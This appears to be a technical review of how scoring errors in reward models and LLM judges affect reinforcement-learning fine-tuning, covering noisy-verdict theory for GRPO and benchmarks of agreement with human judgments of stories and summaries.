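Errors shared by all the rollouts on a prompt are harder to deal with. Eight stories from one policy may have the same ornate opening, and a reward model that scores ornate openings too highly will overrate all eight. Pairwise accuracy within a prompt can't reveal this, because the shared part of the error cancels from every comparison. Averaging over rollouts doesn't remove the shared part either. If the errors on any two rollouts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging eight rollouts reduces the error variance only as much as 2.6 independent ones would, and no number of rollouts does better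 than 3.3 independent ones. The prompt offset is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1.

### Variance as a signal and as noise

Continuous scores avoid the pass mark, but errors affect their variance too. Write each score as the part that reflects quality plus an error that averages zero for every response. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, and the covariance here is zero, so

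observed variance = V + N

where V is the variance due to quality and N is the variance due to error. For 0/1 verdicts, V is (1 − a − b)² p(1 − p) and N is p·b(1 − b) + (1 − p)·a(1 − a), which together equal q(1 − q).

A developer who selects prompts by variance may therefore be selecting noise. Suppose a set of summaries has V = 0.5 and N = 0.2, and a set of experimental poems has V = 0.1 and N = 1.0. The poems have the higher observed variance, 1.1 compared with 0.7, but less than a tenth of that variance reflects quality.

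In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested selection by variance on language-model agents that solve puzzles, mathematics problems and other tasks with automatic scoring. Their filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a set share of the batch's total variance, such as 90%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it raised the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9%. In a separate experiment, they split the prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained on one quarter at a time. The two highest-variance quarters gave success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the two lowest gave 10.7% and 11.0%.

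These gains depend on the variance mostly reflecting what the agent did. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses ice and sometimes slips in the wrong direction by chance. The filter helped when up to 50% of the environment's behaviour was random, but gave no advantage at 80–100%. Chance moves aren't scoring errors, but they add to the variance in the same way. The experiments didn't use a learned reward model, so they don't show how much of this benefit would remain for stories.

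*RAGEN-2* also bounds the quality of the gradient that a prompt supplies. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the prompt's expected gradient divided by the typical error of an estimate from G rollouts. In the notation above, the bound is

SNR ≤ √G · √((V + N) / N)

The proof bounds the numerator and the denominator separately. The gradient is a product of advantages and score functions (the directions that make each rollout more probable), so its length is at most √(V + N) times the typical length of a score function. The scoring errors alone contribute an estimation error of at least √(N/G) times the same typical length, which cancels when the first bound is divided by the second.

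The bound is valid, but it doesn't identify useless prompts. When the scores are pure noise, V is zero and so is the true SNR, yet the bound equals √G, or 2.8 for eight rollouts. A small change to the proof fixes this. The errors average zero for every response, so they drop out of the expected gradient, and V can replace V + N in the numerator:

SNR ≤ √(G · V / N)

This version gives at most 4.5 for the summaries and 0.9 for the poems, which is the right order. To use it, a developer has to estimate N separately. Having an LLM judge score the same story several times shows how much of N comes from random variation in its scores. A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so a developer can find its errors only by comparing its scores with human ratings or with those of other reward models.

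GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives even tiny score differences the same spread as large ones, including differences that come from error alone. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that the noise in the normalised gradient has a floor proportional to N/(V + N), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the scores contain no information about quality. Without the division, the floor is proportional to N itself, so small errors have little effect.

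### Why reinforcement learning can tolerate noisy verdicts

Noisy verdicts don't necessarily prevent a policy from improving. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with 0/1 rewards that are sometimes wrong. In their notation, p is the probability of a *bad* answer, or one minus the pass rate. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, it changes during training as

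dp/dt = −η · (J / s) · p²(1 − p)²

η is the learning rate, s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and J = 1 − a − b is Youden's index, the probability that a good answer passes minus the probability that a bad one does. Every other factor is positive, so bad answers become rarer if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results after two passes over the data are averages of five runs:

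| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as the theory predicts. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which may be because they make early updates slower. With a pass rate of 12.8%, s is 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 when all are false positives, so by the equation early updates are more than twice as fast with false negatives.

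In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. Their training runs were too short to confirm that the endpoint stays the same, and the claim applies only without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues find that the endpoint depends on the noise, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noisy verdicts lead to a strictly lower final pass rate. Errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting model.

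A reward model too noisy to provide useful difficulty weights could still train a policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient on each prompt is J times the gradient from error-free verdicts, where J is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If both rates are 30%, J is 0.4. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, all the expected gradients shrink by the same factor, which preserves the built-in weighting by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Prompts the policy never solves add noise to the gradient, but that noise averages to zero.

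By the same result, GRPO's built-in weight changes from √(p(1 − p)) to J · p(1 − p)/√(q(1 − q)). At a 30% error rate, the denominator stays between 0.46 and 0.50, so the weight is nearly proportional to p(1 − p).

PACED lacks this protection because it would take its weight from the reward model but its gradient from the teacher. On a prompt where the student always fails, the teacher's gradient doesn't average to zero over false passes and failures. If the reward model wrongly passed 30% of bad responses and wrongly failed 30% of good ones, that gradient would enter the update at 84% of the maximum weight. Xu and colleagues report that 17% of their problems began with a pass rate below 0.2 and 32% with one above 0.8. At the same error rates, these problems, about half of the training set, would receive between 45% and 49% of the total weight.

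### Does PACED's robustness theorem cover these errors?

Xu and colleagues defend their weight with a theorem about misjudging the ideal curve. It builds on a formula for efficiency, the loss reduction that one training step guarantees with the chosen weight, divided by the reduction that the best weight guarantees. If the chosen weight is k times the best one,

efficiency = 2k − k² = 1 − (1 − k)²

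Small errors in a weight have little effect, since a weight 10% too large reduces efficiency by only 1%. At twice the correct weight (k = 2) the guaranteed gain is zero, and at larger weights it is negative.

The theorem supposes that the best weight is pᵅ(1 − p)ᵝ multiplied by an unknown factor, which may vary with p but always lies between e^(−δ) and e^δ. It applies when gradients are noisy, so that the best weight is proportional to the squared SNR. Among all weights chosen without knowing the factor, one proportional to pᵅ(1 − p)ᵝ has the best worst-case efficiency at every p, and that efficiency is

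sech²(δ) ≥ 1 − δ²

If the unknown factor stays within 35% of 1 (δ = 0.3), at least 91.5% of the efficiency remains. If it can halve or double the best weight, at least 64% remains.

Xu and colleagues also cite the theorem as a reason outdated pass rates do little harm. But the theorem covers uncertainty about the best weight when the pass rate is known, whereas an outdated pass rate or a reward model's error puts the wrong pass rate into the formula. If the true pass rate is p and the one used is q, the theorem would apply only if the ratio of the weight used to the correct weight, q(1 − q)/(p(1 − p)), stayed within fixed limits.

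The two weights stay close in the middle of the range. With 30% errors in both directions, their ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 and 1.3 at p = 0.25, but it rises to 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 21 at p = 0.01. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite δ bounds it. If the weights agree at p = 0.5, the ratio passes 2 below about p = 0.13 and above about p = 0.87, and the guaranteed gain is negative beyond those points. If errors instead cluster near the pass mark, as in the normal model with 70% accuracy, those points move only to about 0.1 and 0.9, and the ratio is still unbounded.

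Training may still succeed when the guarantee is negative. As symmetric errors grow, the weights approach a constant, and constant weighting is ordinary distillation, which raised the student's MATH-500 score from 69.4% to 76.8%. Symmetric errors would therefore probably only remove PACED's advantage over that baseline. Lopsided errors like RM-Mistral-7B's could leave the student worse off than no weighting, because they shift weight towards the prompts that should be avoided according to the theory.

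### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues turn the error-rate map into a training method. They set aside 20% of the training problems, make half of the answers wrong by altering correct ones, and count the reward model's mistakes to estimate a and b. During training, they replace each verdict r with

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

and subtract the group's average. For Dr.GRPO they stop there. For GRPO they also divide by √Z, where Z is the variance of the corrected rewards minus the part due to scoring errors:

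Z = var(r̂) − [r̄ · b(1 − b) + (1 − r̄) · a(1 − a)] / (1 − a − b)²

Here r̄ is the average corrected reward in the group. Z can be negative in a small group, so they replace any Z below a small positive constant with that constant.

They first corrupted exact verdicts on GSM8K at known rates. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B under Dr.GRPO from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% for training on exact verdicts. They then used real reward models with estimated error rates. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on AceMath-7B-RM's verdicts, improved from 52.5% to 59.2%, and the other three combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On APPS, the gains were 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

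The correction accomplishes less than these results suggest. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts. Under Dr.GRPO, subtracting the group average removes a, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. This doesn't change how much one prompt counts relative to another. It does strengthen the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which should help according to the theory, but a developer could do the same by adjusting the penalty and the learning rate.

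A comparison within the GRPO experiments also indicates how much results vary from run to run. In one version, the researchers corrected the rewards but divided by the ordinary standard deviation. They point out that this division cancels any linear change to the rewards, so this version should perform exactly like uncorrected GRPO. With real reward models, it scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected GRPO in one case and 0.8 points higher in the other. They interpret the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but random variation between runs is a simpler explanation. The full method's gains over uncorrected GRPO, 2.7 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that drop.

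Z may be more useful for difficulty weighting than for GRPO. On average it equals p(1 − p), so a developer could use it as a corrected weight. Unlike the constant factor in Dr.GRPO, it would change the balance between prompts, because it removes the weight that errors add to hopeless and mastered ones. But it is very noisy in small groups. With eight rollouts and a 30% error rate in both directions, four passes give Z = 0.47, three or five give 0.36, two or six give 0.03, and all other counts give negative values, whereas the true weight is always between 0 and 0.25. El Mansouri and colleagues did not test Z as a prompt weight.

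The correction also needs good estimates of the error rates. If the true rates are 30% both ways and a developer sets a at 25%, a prompt the model always fails gets a corrected pass rate of 0.11 and a weight of 0.10 instead of zero. By the sample-size formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimating 1 − a − b to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence would take about 5,500 good responses and 5,500 bad ones at this noise level. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but labels are much harder to get for stories than for mathematics, where altering a number turns a correct answer into a wrong one. People would have to judge the stories against the chosen standard, and do so separately for different kinds of prompt if the error rates vary between them. El Mansouri and colleagues leave that case to future work.

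## How well reward models match human judgments of creative writing

Researchers test reward models for creative writing on fixed sets of texts that people have already judged. Published pairwise accuracies range from about 50%, which is chance level, to just above 80%. Much of that spread comes from who judged the texts and how researchers paired them.

### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs. Researchers at ByteDance and M-A-P, an open-source research community, released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. Two creative-writing instructors designed the tasks, which cover eight genres, from poems to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual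 inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The researchers included a pair of responses in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. They also excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with medians of 962 and 792.

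The four scalar reward models average 52.7% across the two languages and 14 LLM judges average 53.9%, compared with 50% for chance. By the conversion given earlier, 52.7% corresponds to a correlation with quality of about 0.08.

| Reward model | Kind | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Range across English genres (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 | 21.7–59.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 | 44.8–78.3 |
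| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 | 41.4–65.2 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 | 21.7–59.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 | 37.9–64.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 | 52.2–71.3 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 | 65.5–92.0 |

The three generative reward models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for generative reward models comes from only one of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English. Without that model, the English average falls to 60%, which is below the score of the scalar model RM-Mistral-7B.

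The scalar average is also less reliable than it looks. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, so someone almost certainly copied a row by mistake. Leaving out one copy raises the scalar models' English average from 52% to 54%, and leaving out both raises it to 58%. RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% is far above chance, although *Beyond Correctness* calls the scalar models statistically indistinguishable from chance. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would give a score with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. AceMath-7B is a mathematics reward model, so its failure on poems is weak evidence about models built to score writing.

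Accuracy varies widely between genres. AceMath-7B scores 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Among the LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.0% on English poetry but 34.8% on English scripts. Small samples explain some of this variation. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably about 11 pairs, and 18.2% would mean two correct answers.

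Other differences between genres are too consistent to be sampling noise. All 14 LLM judges score below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, with an average of 38% on about 118 pairs, a count inferred from the percentages. This means that on advertisements and speeches, the judges tended to choose the text that annotators liked less. All 14 score above 50% on Chinese fiction, with an average of 66%. If a developer trains on both genres with one judge, no single correction would suit both, because the error rates differ.

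Those judges date from 2025, but somewhat newer ones do little better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judge configurations on 263 of the same pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. Adding a rubric raised average accuracy only from 57.7% to 57.8%. GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points, and no other judge improved. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

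Chen and colleagues also showed the judges each pair in both orders. The verdict changed with the order on 11% of the pairs for Kimi-K2.6, 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 79% for GPT-4o-mini. A changed verdict counts as half right, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall accuracy of 58% implies roughly 72% on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Discarding the changed verdicts would therefore help with that judge, but it would remove more than half the comparisons. It would hardly help with Kimi-K2.6, whose consistent verdicts are right only about 57% of the time.

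### StoryRMB

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, built a benchmark called StoryRMB, in which a scorer has to pick the preferred story out of four. Chance is therefore 25%. The 1,133 items got their labels in different ways:

- In 509 items, a human-written story competes with three machine-written ones. The researchers presumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped 91 further items on which the annotators were unsure.
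- In 394 items, all four stories are machine-written. Four language models scored them, and annotators checked the resulting ranking. If an annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood.
- In the remaining 230 items, the four language models disagreed strongly, so annotators ranked the stories themselves.

GPT-4o, which had also written some of the candidate stories, was the best existing scorer at 66.3%, followed by Grok-3 at 62.4%. The best existing scalar reward model, ArmoRM, scored 49.7%. Four others were below chance: WQRM at 24.0%, the two InternLM2 reward models at 21.3% and 18.7%, and QRM at 14.9%.

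A bias against human prose could produce such low scores. A scorer that never chose the human story, and guessed on the items with only machine-written stories, would get 14% overall, close to QRM's result. Xia and colleagues did find that existing reward models performed much worse on the items with a human story. A scorer with the opposite bias, which always chose the human story when there was one and guessed on the other items, would get 59% without judging quality, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.8%.

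A uniform preference for machine prose would not change how the rollouts rank during training, because they are all machine-written. It would, however, distort difficulty estimates based on win rate against human-written references. The reward model would underrate the references, making every prompt look easier than it is.

Xia and colleagues trained their own models on about 100,000 pairs to improve on the existing ones. Some pairs came from readership figures on Douban, a Chinese website, and others matched a human story with a deliberately worse rewrite by a language model. StoryReward-Qwen reached 75.0%. StoryReward-Llama, which used the same data but a different base model, reached 61.4%, below GPT-4o.

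In the paper's appendix, a language model that scored each story with a widely used evaluation method chose correctly in 94% of the all-machine items and 54% of the items with a human story. Its average, weighted by the number of items, was about 76%, slightly higher than StoryReward-Qwen's. The 94% is partly circular, because language models' votes supplied the initial ranking for most of the all-machine items.

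The test that most resembled training used stories from a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which wrote 16 for each of about 100 premises. Annotators ranked each set, and each reward model selected the story it scored highest. When the StoryReward models' selections were compared with those of each other reward model, theirs was the worse story in fewer than 30% of cases. This is encouraging, but it covers only each model's top choice, and a pass rate depends on the scores of all 16 stories.

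### LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories and the training set has 43,827. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the researchers removed pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The story with more votes also had to be the later post, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed more pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

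A Bradley–Terry reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the votes of a particular community on 78% of test pairs, as did a generative reward model that answers "A" or "B". Among models without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 73%. Most other large models scored about 70%, and small open models scored 58–66%. Training on the community's votes therefore improved agreement more than using a much larger model did.

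However, the best reward model from the 2026 version of *LitBench* transferred poorly to five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of machine-generated or edited text. It scored 67% on one and 47–54% on the other four.

Fein and colleagues also tested the Bradley–Terry reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10–13 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time, which Fein and colleagues describe as a disagreement rate of 40%. The 2026 version of the paper gives 56.4% and 43.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance.

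This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64. If scores are roughly normal, those two stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, while two picked at random are about 1.1 apart. If the log-odds that a reader agrees with the reward model grow in proportion to the gap, 56.4% agreement on the extremes corresponds to between 51% and 52% on two ordinary rollouts. This extrapolation is rough, and much of the disagreement is among the readers themselves, but it suggests that 78% on Reddit stories greatly overstates how well the same model would order a policy's rollouts.

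### Does written reasoning help?

The papers introducing the two pairwise benchmarks reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps reward models judge creative writing. When Fein and colleagues trained a version of their generative reward model to write an explanation before its verdict, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. *Beyond Correctness* concludes from the success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B that judging creative writing may require intermediate reasoning.

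*LitBench* offers the cleaner comparison because it trained both versions on the same pairs. Different developers trained the reward models in WritingPreferenceBench on different data, so the models' scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The benchmark's results for LLM judges also count against the conclusion that reasoning improves accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* reports a correlation of only 0.08 between the judges' reasoning capability and their accuracy, and OpenAI's o3 at its high-effort setting scored 48.1% in English. Chen and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 2.3 points, which is within the noise for 263 pairs.

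The way a model learns to reason probably explains much of the conflict. In *LitBench*, the reward model imitated explanations written by GPT-4.1. As a judge, GPT-4.1 was right on only 70% of the test pairs, and its imitator ended up at 72%. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared training methods for a 4-billion-parameter judge on *LitBench* stories:

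| Training of the reasoning judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning | 64.7 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict | 83.2 |

At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning also beat judges that only give an answer. The answer-only judges were trained by a different method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

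These percentages measure agreement with another learned judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that matches the Reddit votes 79% of the time, so the 83.2% isn't comparable with *LitBench*'s 78%. If the two judges' errors were independent, 83.2% would mean about 69% agreement with the votes. High accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't guarantee a good training signal. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with the judges, the answer-only judges usually gave better results.

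Other evidence is just as mixed. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences, found that a scalar model, Skywork-V2-Qwen3, scored 67.7% on writing, while a generative verifier scored 62.4%. The paper suggests that differences in formatting and phrasing distract generative models when texts are long. By contrast, *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a generative model that critiques two texts before choosing between them, compared with about 78% for the best discriminative models and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures that match *LitBench*'s. These results don't favour either kind of reward model, and training on judgments of similar texts by similar readers appears to matter more.

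### How much readers agree

People disagree about stories too, which limits how accurate any scorer can be. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Each compared pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which. The researchers measured agreement with κ, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, κ was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

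These values imply a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that a share s of readers prefer the more popular text in each pair, and that each option is the popular one half the time. Two random readers then agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², and κ works out as (2s − 1)². The best possible scorer always picks the more popular text, so it matches a random reader with probability

s = (1 + √κ) / 2

The ceiling is 82% for the trained readers and 64% for the general readers, or lower if s varies between pairs. *LitBench*'s 56.4% with crowd workers should therefore be compared with roughly 64%, not 100%. Labels that combine many readers' choices, such as Reddit votes, have a higher ceiling because individual tastes partly average out.

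Averaging readers' judgments doesn't help when groups of readers want different things. The odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that when the AI model had received only instructions and examples, trained readers chose its excerpt over the human writer's about a quarter of the time and general readers about 57% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its version. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges often justified their choices by saying that a text flowed well or was easier to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly identifies a group of mostly lay readers who value readability and varied vocabulary. A policy's win rate against the same human writers could therefore be about 25% or 57%, depending on whose taste the reward model has learned.

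Experts agree only moderately when they judge stories one at a time. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites published pass-or-fail verdicts on 48 stories, for which expert agreement was κ = 0.39 on plot structure and 0.27 on coherence. Such verdicts are the closest human equivalent of a checker's, and with agreement this low, even a pass rate measured by experts would depend on which experts gave the verdicts. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), experienced assessors who scored stories against a common rubric reached a weighted κ of 0.48, and their overall scores correlated at 0.58. *Beyond Correctness* says that its annotators' agreement was measured at the end of their training, but doesn't give the result.

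Language models agree with one another more than people do when scoring stories. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), two trained raters scored 431 stories on creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Their reliability ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The models may share mistakes that averaging their scores would not remove, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

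### Why accuracy within a prompt doesn't measure difficulty

All three benchmarks compare texts written for the same prompt, so they can't detect prompt offsets. A reward model could rank first on all three and still be useless for telling hard prompts from easy ones.

The benchmarks also leave out the closest and hardest decisions, which are common among a policy's rollouts. In WritingPreferenceBench, the preferred English texts average 2.9 on the four-point scale and the rejected ones 1.6. *LitBench* omits pairs with similar vote counts, and StoryRMB omits the human-story items annotators were unsure about.

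Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed across prompts. A reward model with 70% accuracy might be right 70% of the time on every prompt, or 90% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest. In the second case, its difficulty estimates would be informative for some prompts and nearly meaningless for others. The genre results suggest that real scorers are closer to this second case.

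Testing difficulty estimates directly would require human verdicts on many responses to each of many prompts. Researchers could calculate the share of responses that people pass on each prompt, estimate the same share from the reward model's scores, and check whether the two shares rank the prompts similarly. The annotation for WritingPreferenceBench nearly met this requirement. The models wrote 100 responses per task before filtering, and annotators scored individual responses on an absolute scale, so a score of 3 could serve as the pass mark. However, *Beyond Correctness* reports only accuracy on pairs.

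## How well automatic judges match human judgments of summaries

Unlike a story, a summary has a source that readers can check it against. It is *faithful* when the source supports everything in it. Its *coverage* (whether it includes the important points), emphasis and readability remain matters of judgment.

A single score combines several qualities of a summary. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) gives an example with two qualities, completeness and conciseness. Summaries that score 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5 and 0.5 all have the same total. With a pass mark based on that total, a bloated summary and one that omits nearly everything would get the same result. If the total also included faithfulness, a smooth summary with an invented figure could score higher than a dull, accurate one.

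### Comparisons of Reddit summaries

Much of the current practice comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected about 65,000 comparisons, mostly with one labeller choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and trained reward models on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. They asked labellers to weigh essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in that order of importance, so the score combines checkable facts with preferences that readers can't verify.

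Agreement was measured by comparing summaries that a single model had written for the same text, just as a reward model has to compare rollouts. The figures are for the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Source of the summaries | Reward model and labeller agree (%) | Two labellers agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 1.3-billion-parameter model | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Reddit posts, 6.7-billion-parameter model | 69.7 | 70.8 |
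| News articles | 66.5 | 66.9 |

The reward model matched a labeller about as often as a second labeller did, even on news, which it had not been trained on. But a single labeller is a low standard, because by the formula in the previous section, 68.6% agreement between labellers means a scorer could match a labeller up to about 80% of the time. On the same summaries, the majority choice of three or more labellers agreed with the researchers 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the reward model.

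Agreement with human judgments fell to about 62% on pairs of summaries from a policy trained on the reward model's scores. Such pairs were hard for people too, since the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the most difficult ones.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on edited summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time, so it could detect at least one kind of factual error. It also favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

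### The SEAHORSE experiment

Many later benchmarks measure faithfulness separately. One of the largest is SEAHORSE, which has over 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares general LLM judges with a dedicated metric on 7,793 of SEAHORSE's test summaries. The metric is a smaller language model that SEAHORSE's developers fine-tuned on the benchmark's human labels. Each LLM judge received the same instructions as the human annotators and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the article supported the summary.

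The dedicated metric's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.59. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, and their verdicts matched the labels 70–74% of the time. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did no better. All the judges did worst on English, so unfamiliar languages don't explain the gap. Part of the metric's lead may come from having learned the habits of SEAHORSE's annotators.

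The two reasoning models agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. This doesn't show that the models are more reliable judges, because they can agree by making the same mistakes. Suppose each model matches the human label 72% of the time, the middle of the reported range. The models disagree on 11% of the summaries, and exactly one of them matches the label each time they do, so both match it on 66.5% of the summaries and both contradict it on 22.5%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 0.72² + 0.28², or 60%, of the summaries, and both would contradict the label on only 7.8%. When the two models agree, they match the label 75% of the time, so a developer who kept only those verdicts would improve agreement with the human labels by just three points.

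In some of the cases where both judges contradict a rater, the rater may be wrong. If two raters agree 73% of the time and err independently at the same rate, each is wrong about 16% of the time, so two perfect judges would both contradict a rater that often. A developer needs trusted labels to tell when the judges are both right and when they are making the same mistake.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

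If the errors of n judges each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding judges does not reduce the ρσ² part, just as adding rollouts does not reduce the errors they share. A panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the example above, the two reasoning models' errors have a correlation of 0.73, so together the models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like them could not raise that number above 1.4.

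*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of automatic judges on a task close to checking a summary's faithfulness. Nine models from seven families decided whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so one careless rater could not distort it. Because the judges shared errors, the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on a second dataset it was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

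Newer judges make fewer mistakes on some tasks, but they still tend to make the same ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 general preference pairs. The judges' average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Majority voting raised accuracy only to 93.3%. On 300 comparisons about safety, the majority vote was less accurate (68%) than the average judge (71%). Using models from different companies didn't help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. All these figures come from tasks other than summarisation, but correlated errors limit panels that judge summaries in the same way. If every judge on a panel accepts the same plausible but unsupported claim, and most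 of a policy's summaries of an article contain it, the panel will pass nearly all of them.

### Separate scores for faithfulness, coverage and readability

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made coverage easier to check by listing each document's key facts in advance. Human annotators marked which of those facts each summary contained, and separately checked each summary sentence for factual errors. The documents included government reports, medical papers and meeting transcripts. Across English and Chinese, the annotators agreed more about key facts (Krippendorff's α = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (α = 0.58).

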